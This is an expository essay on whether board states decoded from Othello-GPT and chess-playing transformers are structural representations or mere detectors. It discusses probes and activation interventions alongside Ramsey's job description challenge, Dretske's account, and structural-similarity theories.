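# Are the board states decoded from Othello- and chess-playing transformers structural representations or detectors?

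## What is the question about decoded board states?

Othello-GPT is a neural network that continues transcripts of the board game Othello. Its input is a list of moves, such as "d3, c5", and its output is a score for each possible next move. The input includes neither a picture of the board nor the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network and then used the numbers it computes between input and output to determine, with few errors, which of the 64 squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) obtained a similar result with networks trained on the text of chess games.

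Machine-learning researchers usually call such an internal state a representation of the board, or a world model. Philosophers disagree about whether it counts as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that it does, because the state carries information about the board and the network's choice of moves depends on that information. William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, set a stricter test. He counts a state as a representation if a system uses it as a map or model of something, and as a detector if it only responds to a condition and triggers further processing. The question is whether the network uses the decoded board as a model of the position or whether the decoded board merely varies with the position.

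Li and colleagues asked whether the network had memorised surface statistics of its training games or had formed some internal account of the process behind them. That is a different question from what kind of state the decoded board is, which someone can still ask after accepting that the network did more than memorise.

### The two games

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Each square's name combines a letter for its column and a number for its row, counting from the top. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc of their colour on an empty square, and the move is legal only if the new disc flanks at least one opposing disc. A disc flanks opposing discs when they fill a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between it and another disc of the mover's colour.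 All the flanked discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player without a legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

The diagram shows the middle of the board over the first two moves, with B for a black disc, W for a white one, and asterisks for Black's legal replies.

```
   before play        Black plays d3       White plays c5
   b c d e f          b c d e f            b c d e f
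3  . . . . .       3  . . B . .         3  . . B . .
4  . . W B .       4  . . B B .         4  . . B B .
5  . . B W .       5  . . B W .         5  . W W W .
6  . . . . .       6  . . . . .         6  * * * * *
```

Black's disc on d3 flanks the white disc on d4 against the black one on d5, so d4 turns black. White's reply on c5 then flanks d5 against the white disc on e5, so d5 turns white. Black may now play d6 because d5 is white and d4, just beyond it, is black. Both conditions are necessary. A move's legality depends on how the contents of several squares in a line relate to one another, so the game suits a question about structure.

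Chess transcripts pose a somewhat different problem. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, a forerunner of the Othello work, used a notation that gives only the start and end squares of a move. In "f1b5", the moving piece is a bishop, but it can be identified only from the earlier moves. Karvonen used the notation of ordinary chess records ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), which his networks process one character at a time. "Nf3" gives the piece, a knight, and its destination, but not its starting square. A chess square also has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), compared with three in Othello. Chess pieces leave their squares, whereas Othello discs change colour but stay where they are. Karvonen's games came from human players, so the next character depends on the players' skill as well as on which moves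 are legal.

### From a list of moves to activation vectors

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same kind of network as language models such as GPT-4. It treats a game as a sentence and each move as a word. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play starts. The network first replaces each move with 512 numbers. These numbers are random before training, so they don't encode that d3 is next to d4. If the trained network treats the two squares as neighbours, it learned to do so from the games.

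Eight layers then revise the numbers in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions in the list to the current one, and a part called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write this as follows, where $x_t^l$ stands for the 512 numbers at position $t$ on entry to layer $l$, and $h$ runs over the layer's eight attention heads, each of which gathers information in its own way:

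$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \text{Att}_l^h(x_t^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}})$$

(The notation leaves out that attention also draws on the positions before $t$.) Each $x_t^l$ is an activation vector of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies fixed proportions in which to change those numbers. After 30 moves, a game gives a grid of activation vectors with 30 columns, one per position, and one row per layer.

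After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest move into 60 scores, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the actual next move and adjusts the network's weights to make that move more probable. Li and colleagues used a program to generate random legal games for the larger of their two Othello data sets. Such games contain no strategy to learn, so the network does best if it gives probability only to legal moves.

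Some facts about the board can be read directly from the input, a list of moves. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name is in the list. The colour of its disc is harder to work out, because later moves may have flipped it, perhaps several times, and whether a move flipped it depends on what the other squares held at that moment. Li and colleagues point out that no simple weighted sum over the moves gives the colour in general.

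### Probes, and what they leave open

To find out whether activation vectors contain the board, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes one activation vector and predicts one property of the board. They replay each game by the rules to get the right answer for every square, and adjust the probe to fit these answers. They then test it on games they held back from training.

A linear probe for one Othello square computes

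$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights, one row for each state the square can be in. The probe multiplies the activation vector by a row, number by number, and adds up the products to get the score for that state. Each row thus defines a probe direction, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more confidently the probe assigns that state to that square. A nonlinear probe, in the version Li and colleagues used, inserts a step:

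$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of quantities, which no linear probe can do. For example, it can respond to a high value of one quantity only when another is low.

The extra power makes a probe's results harder to interpret, because a strong enough probe might recover the moves from the activations and replay the game itself. A program that replays a game from its list of moves is short. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the nonlinear probes in the first Othello study. The worry applies much less to linear probes. Karvonen reasons that the board is not a linear function of the input, so if a linear probe can read it, the transformer must already have done the nonlinear computation. Experimenters also train the same probes on a network with random weights,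 since anything a probe can read there does not come from the network's training.

Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the board state the probe decodes, because an outside observer trained the probe on the right answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, an activation vector might carry the colour of the piece on d5 as a by-product that no later layer uses.

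### Interventions

Experimenters try to close this gap with an intervention. They change the network's activations without changing the list of moves, then check how its predictions change. Suppose they edit the activations for the last position in the diagram so that a probe now reads d5 as black. On the real board, Black's legal moves are b6, c6, d6, e6 and f6. On the edited board, they are b5, b6, e6, f5 and f6. If the later layers use what the probe reads, the network should stop predicting c6 and d6 and start predicting b5 and f5, even though the moves in its input still lead to the real board.

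Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent: they nudged the activation vector, in small steps, towards values for which the probe reports the altered board. An edit at a single layer tends not to last, because later layers also draw on activations that the edit did not touch, so they repeated it from a chosen layer up to the last. Nanda and colleagues found that one addition per layer is enough,

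$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the probe direction for the wanted state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Karvonen removed chess pieces by subtracting the corresponding direction. To score an Othello edit, the experimenters count the legal moves on the edited board, take that many of the network's top predictions, and add up the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. A network that ignored the edit to d5 would make four errors. In both games the predictions mostly followed the edited board.

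Interventions give considerably better evidence than decoding. Millière and Buckner list three requirements for a representation in mainstream philosophical theories: it should carry information about its object, affect behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and be capable of being wrong. A probe gives evidence about the first requirement and an intervention about the second. But an intervention on d5 shows only that the state for d5 matters, not that its relation to the state for d4 matters. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes this point about a well-known experiment on how language models store facts, which traced the effects of particular activations but did not examine relations between them.

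### Two descriptions of the same network

On one description, Othello-GPT contains 64 separate detectors, one for each square. Each detector takes one of three values depending on what its square holds, and it raises the scores of some moves and lowers those of others. The detectors are like smoke alarms that each respond to one room and set off that room's sprinkler, regardless of which rooms are next to each other. On the other description, the network contains a single structure whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the squares. The later layers use this structure as a stand-in for the board and work out which moves are legal from those relations.

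The findings sketched above do not settle which description is right, because both predict that probes will succeed and that edits to single squares will change the moves. A set of probes gives a reading for each square, and the experimenter arranges the 64 readings in eight rows of eight. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to that arrangement needs separate evidence. The pictures in the research papers can make the question look easier than it is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the discovery to coming across a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows the exact position in one's own game, and concludes that whoever laid them out must be keeping track of the board. Seeds in a grid, however, already lie next to one another as the squares do. The contrast between the two descriptions may also be less sharp than it sounds, since enough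 detectors, connected in the right way, might simply be a map.

The answer matters to people who doubt that cognition requires inner representations. Enactivists, for example, understand cognition as an interaction between an agent and its environment, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) contrasts with the processing of internal representations. An enactivist might say that an animal has little need of a model when it can look at the world again. Othello-GPT is an awkward case for this view because it has no board to look at, though an enactivist might reply that its world is the list of moves, which it can consult in full at every step. If the decoded squares are only detectors, anti-representationalists can accept every experimental result and still deny that the network represents anything. If the squares form a structure that the network uses as a stand-in for the board, then training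 on prediction alone has produced an inner model in a system with no body. That would make it harder to dismiss inner models as something theorists read into a mechanism, though it would not refute enactivism about animals.

Others reach the sceptical conclusion from the philosophy of language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) classes language models as anti-representationalist by nature, arguing that training on text alone gives them no perceptual contact with anything outside language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) accepts that a system may contain a world model but argues that the model's significance depends entirely on human interpretation, because nothing in the system determines which of its simplifications are mistakes. Othello is well suited to examining that claim because the rules determine what every square holds, every activation can be inspected,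 and an experimenter can put a wrong disc into the decoded board and count the illegal moves that result.

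## What is the job description challenge, and why are detectors said to fail it?

The job description challenge, which William Ramsey sets out in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show that it functions as one in the system that contains it. Ramsey recalls that as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, he asked researchers how the units of their neural networks functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He posed the challenge because he came to think that cognitive scientists would call almost any inner state a representation if it had a regular cause and an effect on behaviour. On that usage, any working mind would have representations, so the claim that minds use them would be empty.

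### What the challenge demands

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, Ramsey explains the demand with an analogy. He imagines a biologist who claims that a structure in an organ is a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who claims that a brain or a computer contains a representation has to say, in causal or computational terms, what the state does that makes it a representation. In particular, what the state is about must be relevant to how the system uses it.

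An answer to the challenge can fail in two ways. A theorist may say that some part of the brain consults an inner map, without explaining how a part of a brain can consult anything. That puts a small mind inside the mind, and the small mind needs explaining too. Or the theorist may explain the state's role fully but describe a role that countless other things also play. Ramsey finds this second fault in a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, which says that one thing designates another if a process that takes the first as input behaves in a way that depends on the second. Ramsey points out that how his digestive system responds to a cold beer depends on what else he has eaten, so the beer would designate the food under Newell's definition.

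The job description challenge assumes that a scientific use of "representation" must answer to the ordinary notion. To show why, Ramsey imagines a doctor with a "representational theory of disease" whose "representations" are ordinary viruses and bacteria. These explain the illness, but nothing in the explanation depends on their representing anything. Theorists who posit representations also usually expect false ones to explain some errors, and a state that could never be false could not explain errors this way. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) notes that the philosopher Robert Rupert denies that a theoretical term has to answer to the ordinary notion.

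If "represents the board" means only "varies with the board and affects the predicted moves", experiments have already shown that Othello-GPT represents the board, and there is little left to argue about. Ramsey's challenge is to explain what calling a state a representation adds to that description. He gives no definition that would settle the matter, because he thinks the ordinary concept covers a cluster of different things with no shared essence. One has to look at what a state does and judge whether that is recognisably what a representation does. He admits that this is a judgement call, so two people could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether its states are representations.

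### Why a theory of content is not enough

Philosophers had already tried to explain how a physical state could be about something by appealing to its causes, its evolutionary function or its role in reasoning. Ramsey asks what makes such a state function as a representation, and he thinks these theories mostly answer a different question. In his example, a compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. That explains the needle's content, but someone could understand it without knowing what a compass is for. The compass functions as a representation because a traveller uses the needle's position to work out directions.

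A thing can also share the structure of something else without representing it. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Such use is hard for a cognitive theory to describe, because a theory meant to explain minds cannot assume a mind as the user.

In Othello-GPT, a probe direction correlates with a black disc on d5. If the activations represent something, this correlation helps explain why their content is d5 rather than c4, but it doesn't explain how the model uses them.

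### Four notions of representation

Ramsey sorts theories in cognitive science by their reason for calling a state a representation, and he finds four such reasons. He thinks two of them meet the challenge, and he associates both with classical theories, which treat thinking as computation over discrete inner symbols.

The first is the input-output notion. As Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, a computation takes representations as input and gives representations as output, and a large computation usually consists of smaller ones. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition, for instance, contains a part that adds. When we describe that part as adding, we treat its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. If we could divide Othello-GPT into a part that works out the colours of the discs and a part that works out legal moves from those colours, we would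 have a similar reason to call what passes between them a representation.

The second notion Ramsey accepts is structural representation, where a state serves as part of a map or model. He traces it to the philosopher Charles Peirce's icons, signs connected to their objects by a shared structure, as pictures and diagrams are. He rejects the receptor notion, which descends from Peirce's indices, signs connected to their objects by a causal or law-like link. For example, tree rings are an index of a tree's age because its age determines how many it has.

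The last notion is tacit representation, in which a system's wiring embodies its know-how and no separate state represents it. One might say that Othello-GPT's weights tacitly represent the flanking rule, because together they make the network favour moves that obey it. Ramsey replies that this describes only what the system is disposed to do. Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with him here, though he disputes nearly every other step of the argument in his blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*. The decoded board is not tacit in this sense, because it is a particular state that an experimenter can find and edit. The remaining question is whether that state is a structural representation or a receptor.

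### Why a map passes

One of Ramsey's examples of a structural representation is a family tree that a system uses to work out how people are related. Suppose a machine starts from two names, follows the lines upwards until they meet, counts the steps and prints "cousins". In a second version of the example, meaningless symbols replace the names, and the machine works just as well. An engineer can describe every step without mentioning people, but that description doesn't explain why the output is right about an actual family. It is right because the marks stand for people and the lines for parenthood, so a path through the tree matches a chain of relatives. As Sprevak reconstructs the argument, it would otherwise be mysterious that a system could succeed in the world by examining the structure of something inside it.

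Ramsey argues that this explanation doesn't need anyone to read the tree. He imagines two cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend, first with drivers and then with machinery in their place. In one car, when something pushes a rod inwards, the rod turns the steering wheel the opposite way, so the car steers away from whatever it touches. In the other, a rudder moves along a groove, and the front wheels point the same way as the rudder. If the groove has the shape of the bend and the rudder advances in step with the car, the car gets round without touching anything.

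The rods in the first car are receptors, and the groove in the second is a map. We can explain how the first car succeeds by saying what pushes each rod and what the rod then does. The second car succeeds because the groove's curves have the same order and angles as the road's. If a mechanic swapped the two halves of the groove, each half would still steer the wheels exactly as before, but the car would leave the road. Although nothing reads the groove, the explanation still depends on a match between its shape and the road's.

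### Why a relay fails

On the receptor notion, a state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, notes that neuroscientists often call such a state a detector. The standard examples are cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies. This definition is too broad. Mikio Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, lists among the consequences Ramsey draws that smoke would represent fire and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

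Ramsey's best-known case is the firing pin of a gun. The pin reliably responds to the trigger and sets off the round. That explains the shot, and adding that the pin represents the trigger's position explains nothing further. According to Sprevak, Ramsey thinks the same of an edge-detecting cell, whose supposed content adds nothing to an explanation that cites its dependence on edges and its effects on other cells. Ramsey therefore calls such states relays. If relays counted as representations, the idea that cognition involves representations would amount only to what he, quoted by Ward, calls a "remarkably boring thesis", that some of the states involved have specific triggers.

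The firing pin comparison raises a problem for the usual evidence about Othello-GPT, because the pin would pass both probing and intervention tests. An observer could read the trigger's position from the pin, and striking the pin by hand would fire the gun without anyone touching the trigger.

### Dretske's reply and Ramsey's answer

The philosopher Fred Dretske had already seen that correlation was not enough, and in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he added a requirement about history. As Sprevak puts it, a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition in the right way and the system came to use the state because of that dependence. For example, an animal's brain may contain a state that happens to occur when food is near. If learning connects the state to feeding movements because of that correlation, the state acquires the job of indicating food. Smoke does not count as a representation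 on this account because it has no such job.

The added condition also allows for error. A frog's fly detectors respond to small pellets as well as to flies. On the simple receptor notion, they would represent "fly or pellet" and could never be wrong. If their function is to indicate flies, a response to a pellet is a mistake.

Ramsey answers that the firing pin meets this condition too, since gunsmiths put it there because it responds to the trigger. Akagi describes two further objections. First, Dretske assumes that if a system incorporates a part because it carries information, then the part's function is to carry information. Ramsey denies that this follows, since the firing pin's function might just be to strike when the trigger moves. Second, a part can malfunction without representing anything falsely. If a pin strikes on its own, it has malfunctioned, but we wouldn't say it had misrepresented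 the trigger.

The disagreement between Dretske and Ramsey matters here because the decoded squares fit Dretske's account rather well. If a state that tracks the colour of d5 affects how the model scores moves, it plausibly does so because tracking the colour improved the model's predictions during training. A follower of Dretske would therefore say that probes, interventions and the facts about training come close to showing that Othello-GPT represents its board. Ramsey would say they show a set of very well-placed relays. He relies on the judgement that a firing pin represents nothing, and on the further claim that a trained detector does nothing relevantly different. Most people share his judgement about the firing pin, but a critic can do so and still reject the claim about trained detectors.

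### The verdict on neural networks

Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple connected units, spoke of representations just as classical theorists did. Ramsey found no good reason for this in their work or in much of neuroscience. Connectionists usually called a unit's activity a representation because it responded to certain inputs and influenced what came next, which makes it a receptor. When they said that the connections stored knowledge, they were relying on the tacit notion of representation. Ramsey concluded that cognitive scientists were moving away from representations without noticing, and that the newer theories were closer to behaviourism than their proponents supposed.

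If those theories are true, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them might not exist, since a belief is supposed to be a representation. Ramsey does not assert this outright. In a comment on Piccinini's post, he says he endorses no particular theory of the mind's architecture, and that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may take it as a reason to doubt this kind of connectionism. He also describes himself as a defender of representations who is trying to stop the word "representation" from being applied to everything.

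The argument doesn't depend on a network's size or design, so it applies directly to transformers. An activation vector from which a probe can decode the board would be a receptor, however accurate the probe. Claims that the network "knows the rules" would rest on its dispositions. A researcher who infers that the network has a world model because its activations encode the board would be making the same inference that Ramsey encountered in San Diego. The argument challenges certain reasons for saying that a transformer contains representations, but it doesn't show that a transformer can't contain them. A transformer that used its activations the way the second car uses its groove would meet the challenge, whether or not it operated on classical symbols.

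### Where critics press the argument

Several critics think that Ramsey gave up on neural networks too early. Sprevak points out that neuroscientists and connectionists also explain success by supposing that a system draws inferences from an inner model, so the structural notion is not exclusive to classical theories. Piccinini agrees that connectionists can use it, but doubts that it is robust enough without support from something like Dretske's account. The objection seems right in that a network's states can stand in relations that mirror those of its target, but whether they do in a given case is an empirical question.

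A second criticism is that the argument may also count against classical theories. Maps and computations may look like representations only because we have in mind an agent who uses them. If so, classical theories fail the challenge too, and it can no longer separate them from the newer ones. The natural defence is the driverless car, whose groove has no user. But one could reply that without the driver the groove is just another piece of machinery, pushing the wheels as mindlessly as the rods do. The defence then rests entirely on the difference in explanation, since a match of shape explains one car's success but not the other's. Some critics deny even that difference and hold that receptors and structural representations are a single kind.

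Akagi defends receptors by asking when scientists use the word "representation". They don't say that firing pins represent anything, so they cannot be following the simple receptor notion. Akagi suggests that they call a state a representation only when it belongs to a mechanism that produces behaviour in something they regard as an organism, meaning something with goals and behaviour that serves them. A frog easily qualifies, a gun does not, and Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans in a laboratory at MIT, is a borderline case. Othello-GPT would presumably be another, and people would differ over whether predicting legal moves counts as a goal. The proposal explains scientists' usage better than Ramsey's does. It is less helpful for Othello-GPT, because Akagi describes when people ascribe representations and leaves open which states really are representations.

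Ward accepts the challenge and extends it to directive states, which shape what a system does. The counterpart of a receptor is then a trigger, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. A spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, and Ward denies that it represents a command to contract. A directive state counts as a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in the premotor cortex can bring about grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions. Ward concedes that this depends on how finely one distinguishes behaviours. If 80 and 90 heartbeats a minute count as two behaviours, even a heart might qualify.

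A decoded square varies with the board and shifts the scores of moves. Under Ward's criterion, a square that fails as a description does not count as an instruction just because it shifts those scores, since triggers also reliably change the output. Ward takes no position on whether receptors represent.

Another of Sprevak's objections bears most directly on the decoded board. He accuses Ramsey of confusing the two questions that the compass was meant to separate. Ramsey holds that a model has its content because its structure matches that of its target. Sprevak replies that a structural match is not enough, since the letters of his car registration share a structure with those of his dog's name and neither represents the other. Requiring a match is also too strict, because a crude map of the United Kingdom still represents the United Kingdom. Something else, such as a causal link, might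 determine what the parts of a model are about, while their use as a model makes them representations. In that case a detector could pass the challenge as part of a larger model. Sprevak thinks the edge and face detectors of neuroscience generally do, because their activity stands in for edges and faces when the system reasons about the world.

In Othello-GPT, then, 64 detectors could be the parts of a map. Sprevak assumes that detectors in brains work together in this way, but someone has to show that they do so in the network. In the opening position shown earlier, the network would have to predict Black's reply d6 by combining its states for d5 and d4 in a way that reflects where those squares lie on the board. Its success would also have to depend on how well the relations among its states match the relations among the squares.

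## When is a structural similarity exploited?

A network's success can depend on a match between its states and the board only if the two do match. Philosophers have defined such a match precisely, but under their definition almost anything matches almost anything else. Most of the argument is therefore about how a system must use a match for one of its states to count as a representation.

### The definition, and a map of three towns

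*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) takes its definition of structural similarity from the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Two systems, each made up of objects and relations among them, are structurally similar if at least some objects and relations of the first can be paired one to one with objects and relations of the second, so that whenever a relation holds among objects in the first system, its partner holds among their partners in the second. The relations have to match, but the objects need not be alike (a dot on a map can stand for a town without looking like one), so O'Brien and Opie call this second-order resemblance.

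Nicholas Shea, another philosopher of cognitive science, writes the condition as a formula for a single inner relation $V$ and a single outer relation $H$. If $f$ is the mapping that takes each inner item $v_i$ to an outer item, then for all $i$ and $j$

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

Shea's condition requires that two inner items stand in relation $V$ exactly when the outer items they map to stand in relation $H$. It is stricter than O'Brien and Opie's because it also requires $V$ to hold wherever $H$ does, but looser because two inner items may map to the same outer one.

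Suppose a map has three dots, p, q and r, labelled with the names of three towns, Aston, Barton and Colby.

| Dots | Distance on the map | Towns | Distance on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 2 cm | Aston and Barton | 20 km |
| q and r | 3 cm | Barton and Colby | 30 km |
| p and r | 4 cm | Aston and Colby | 40 km |

Let $V$ be "less than 2.5 cm apart" and $H$ "less than 25 km apart". $V$ holds only of p and q, and $H$ holds only of Aston and Barton, so $V$ and $H$ agree on all three pairs and the map meets Shea's condition. If the printer swaps the labels on q and r, the close dots p and q stand for Aston and Colby, which are far apart, and the distant dots p and r stand for Aston and Barton, which are close. $V$ and $H$ now agree on only one of the three pairs, so structural similarity comes in degrees.

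The two relations can be of different kinds. On a weather map, differences in colour match differences in temperature. In a brain or a neural network, the inner relation might be a tendency to become active together, or an angle between two directions in activation space.

### Why similarity alone is too cheap

The mathematician Max Newman found the problem with this idea while responding to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman replied that we would then know hardly anything about them. If we may choose the relation freely, any collection with the right number of members has any structure we like.

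The proof is to take any outer relation $H$ and any one-to-one mapping $f$, and define $V$ as the relation that holds between two inner items exactly when $H$ holds between the outer items they map to. Shea's formula is then true by definition, whatever the inner items are like. For example, three dots, or three coins in a drawer, form three pairs. A symmetric relation such as "close to" either holds or fails for each pair, so there are eight possible relations, and any pattern of near and far among three towns matches one of them.

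Newman anticipated the objection that a relation of this sort is just a list of pairs and that a real relation needs something more behind it. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. A real relation, "denoted by letters of different alphabets", holds between exactly these pairs. Newman saw no way to dismiss such relations as trivial, because we can't tell trivial relations from important ones among things about which we know nothing else. He concluded that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns a "given, definite, relation".

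Shea shows how the same problem arises for animals. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to its sound without comparing it with the other two calls, so the match makes no difference to what the monkey does.

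A decoded Othello board can be matched just as easily. If we define two of the 64 states that the probes read as neighbours whenever their squares touch, the states mirror the layout of the board perfectly, but so would 64 coins assigned to the squares under the same definition. The claim that a network's states are isomorphic to the board is therefore almost uninformative unless one names the relation among the states.

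### Fixing the inner relation in advance

Newman's own remark suggests the solution. If we specify the inner relation before we compare it with anything, a match is a fact that could have been otherwise. Distance on a paper map is such a relation. Anyone with a ruler can measure it without knowing where the towns are, and the measurements might not have matched the towns' actual distances.

Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of dots to decide whether the inner relation holds. With three dots, the result matches the towns one time in eight. With 64 squares there are 2,016 pairs, and the chance of matching the pattern of touching squares is one in $2^{2016}$. So if a relation picked out beforehand matches the board even approximately, the match needs an explanation.

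The mapping also has to be fixed in advance. If we could decide afterwards which dot stands for which town, any three dots with a single close pair would fit any three towns with a single close pair. Fixing the mapping is fairly easy in a probed network, because each state maps to the square whose contents it tracks. Deciding which relation among the states matters is much harder.

A structural similarity may go unused even when the relation it must match is fixed, as with Ramsey's driftwood, so the accounts that follow also require that the similarity be used.

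### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that a structural similarity makes something a representation when it helps to cause a system's success. Following Shea and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they call such a similarity "fuel for success". Ramsey had said that we sometimes need to mention the similarity to explain how a system succeeds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the stronger causal claim because a sceptic could accept Ramsey's point and still regard talk of representations as a useful fiction. If the similarity is a cause, it contributes to the system's success whether or not anyone finds it convenient to mention.

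A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together give a system some capacity. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that capacity. The heart pumps and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps circulate blood, so pumping is its function. On this account, a structural representation is a part that contributes by being structurally similar to a target. The mechanism succeeds partly because the part is similar enough to the target, and too little similarity can make it fail.

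They interpret "because" using the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, $X$ causes $Y$ if there are circumstances in which an intervention that changed $X$, and no other variable, would change $Y$. The intervention must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$ or be correlated with other causes of $Y$. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski let $X$ be the degree of similarity between the inner structure and its target, and $Y$ the degree of success, which experimenters may measure in whatever way suits the task. The system exploits the similarity if raising $X$ raises $Y$ and lowering $X$ lowers $Y$.

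In the three-town example, $X$ could be the number of pairs that agree, and $Y$ the share of trips on which a traveller who wants the nearest town picks the right one. Swapping two labels lowers $X$ from three to one and sends a traveller in Aston 40 km to Colby when Barton is only 20 km away.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect success to rise with similarity only up to a point, because a map that showed every detail of the ground would be too slow to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts badly. This is sensible, but it makes the account a little harder to refute. If an increase in similarity fails to help, a defender can say that the system had already passed that point, so lowering the similarity is a cleaner test.

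### The rat's cognitive map

Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain containing place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. The psychologist Edward Tolman suggested in the 1940s that rats learn "something like a field map" of their surroundings, and the discoverers of place cells claimed to have found it. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* calls Tolman's analogy unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet inside the brain. Neuroscientists now use "cognitive map" to mean a pattern of activity that corresponds to the world in a way that lets operations on it yield, for example, the shortest path between two places.

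An experimenter who records enough place cells can work out where the rat is, much as one can use a probe to decode what is on square d5. Shea points out that this doesn't show that the rat has a map. Neighbouring cells in the hippocampus don't stand for neighbouring places, so the cells' positions don't form a picture of the arena. The rat could also use each cell on its own. For example, it could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner fires, without using any relation between that cell and the others.

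The better evidence for a map comes from co-activation, the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate one another. When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken, and they also fire in sequences that match a route it is about to take. Suppose the rat activates several such sequences that end at food, then follows the shortest. (This is Shea's simplification, since the search probably runs across the whole array of cells at once.) The rat would then be using co-activation in place of distance, and its choice would be good to the extent that co-activation matches distance.

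Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe an imagined experiment that would test this. One would put a rat in a maze it has already learned, alter the pattern of co-activation so that it fits the maze less well by a known amount, and count how often the rat finds the food. If the rat exploits the similarity, its performance should drop in proportion. They say only that the sequences "presumably" serve as a basis for planning, so the example illustrates their standard but does not establish that any brain meets it. An experimenter can carry out this kind of intervention directly on a neural network.

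The rat's success depends on how well its map fits the maze, not on either one alone. One might object that the similarity doesn't cause success, because the experimenter alters only the rat's brain, and the brain's structure could explain success by itself. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by separating what a system does from whether it succeeds. A given change to the brain makes the rat turn left instead of right, whatever the maze is like, but whether turning left leads to food depends on the maze. If someone rebuilt the maze to fit the altered map, the rat would behave differently than before the change and succeed just as often.

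That reply affects how to interpret the interventions on Othello-GPT. We can tell that the predicted moves changed just by observing the network, but to say whether it now does better or worse, we have to decide whether to judge those moves against the real board or the edited one.

### How a map differs from a detector

So far the account doesn't separate structural representations from detectors, because damage to a detector also spoils a system's performance. A thermostat, for example, contains a two-metal strip that bends as the room warms up and switches the furnace on or off. If we bend the strip by hand, the room gets too hot or too cold. The strip's possible shapes also form a series that matches the series of temperatures, which is one reason the philosopher Alex Morgan argued that detectors and structural representations are the same thing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that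 detectors differ from structural representations in two ways.

The first concerns relations. A thermostat's strip could have a shape at 33°C that is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The order of the shapes would then no longer match the order of the temperatures. The thermostat would still work as well as before, provided that the odd shape still occurred at 33°C and still put the furnace in the state that suits 33°C. Each shape controls the furnace on its own, so the thermostat doesn't use the relations among the shapes. A map would stop working if its dots were rearranged in this way, because a dot helps a traveller only through its position relative to other dots and lines.

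This suggests a more demanding test than the edit to d5. An experimenter would have to disturb the relations among the states while keeping each state tied to its own condition. If the system still performed as well as before, its states would be detectors, no matter how closely their relations had matched those in the target.

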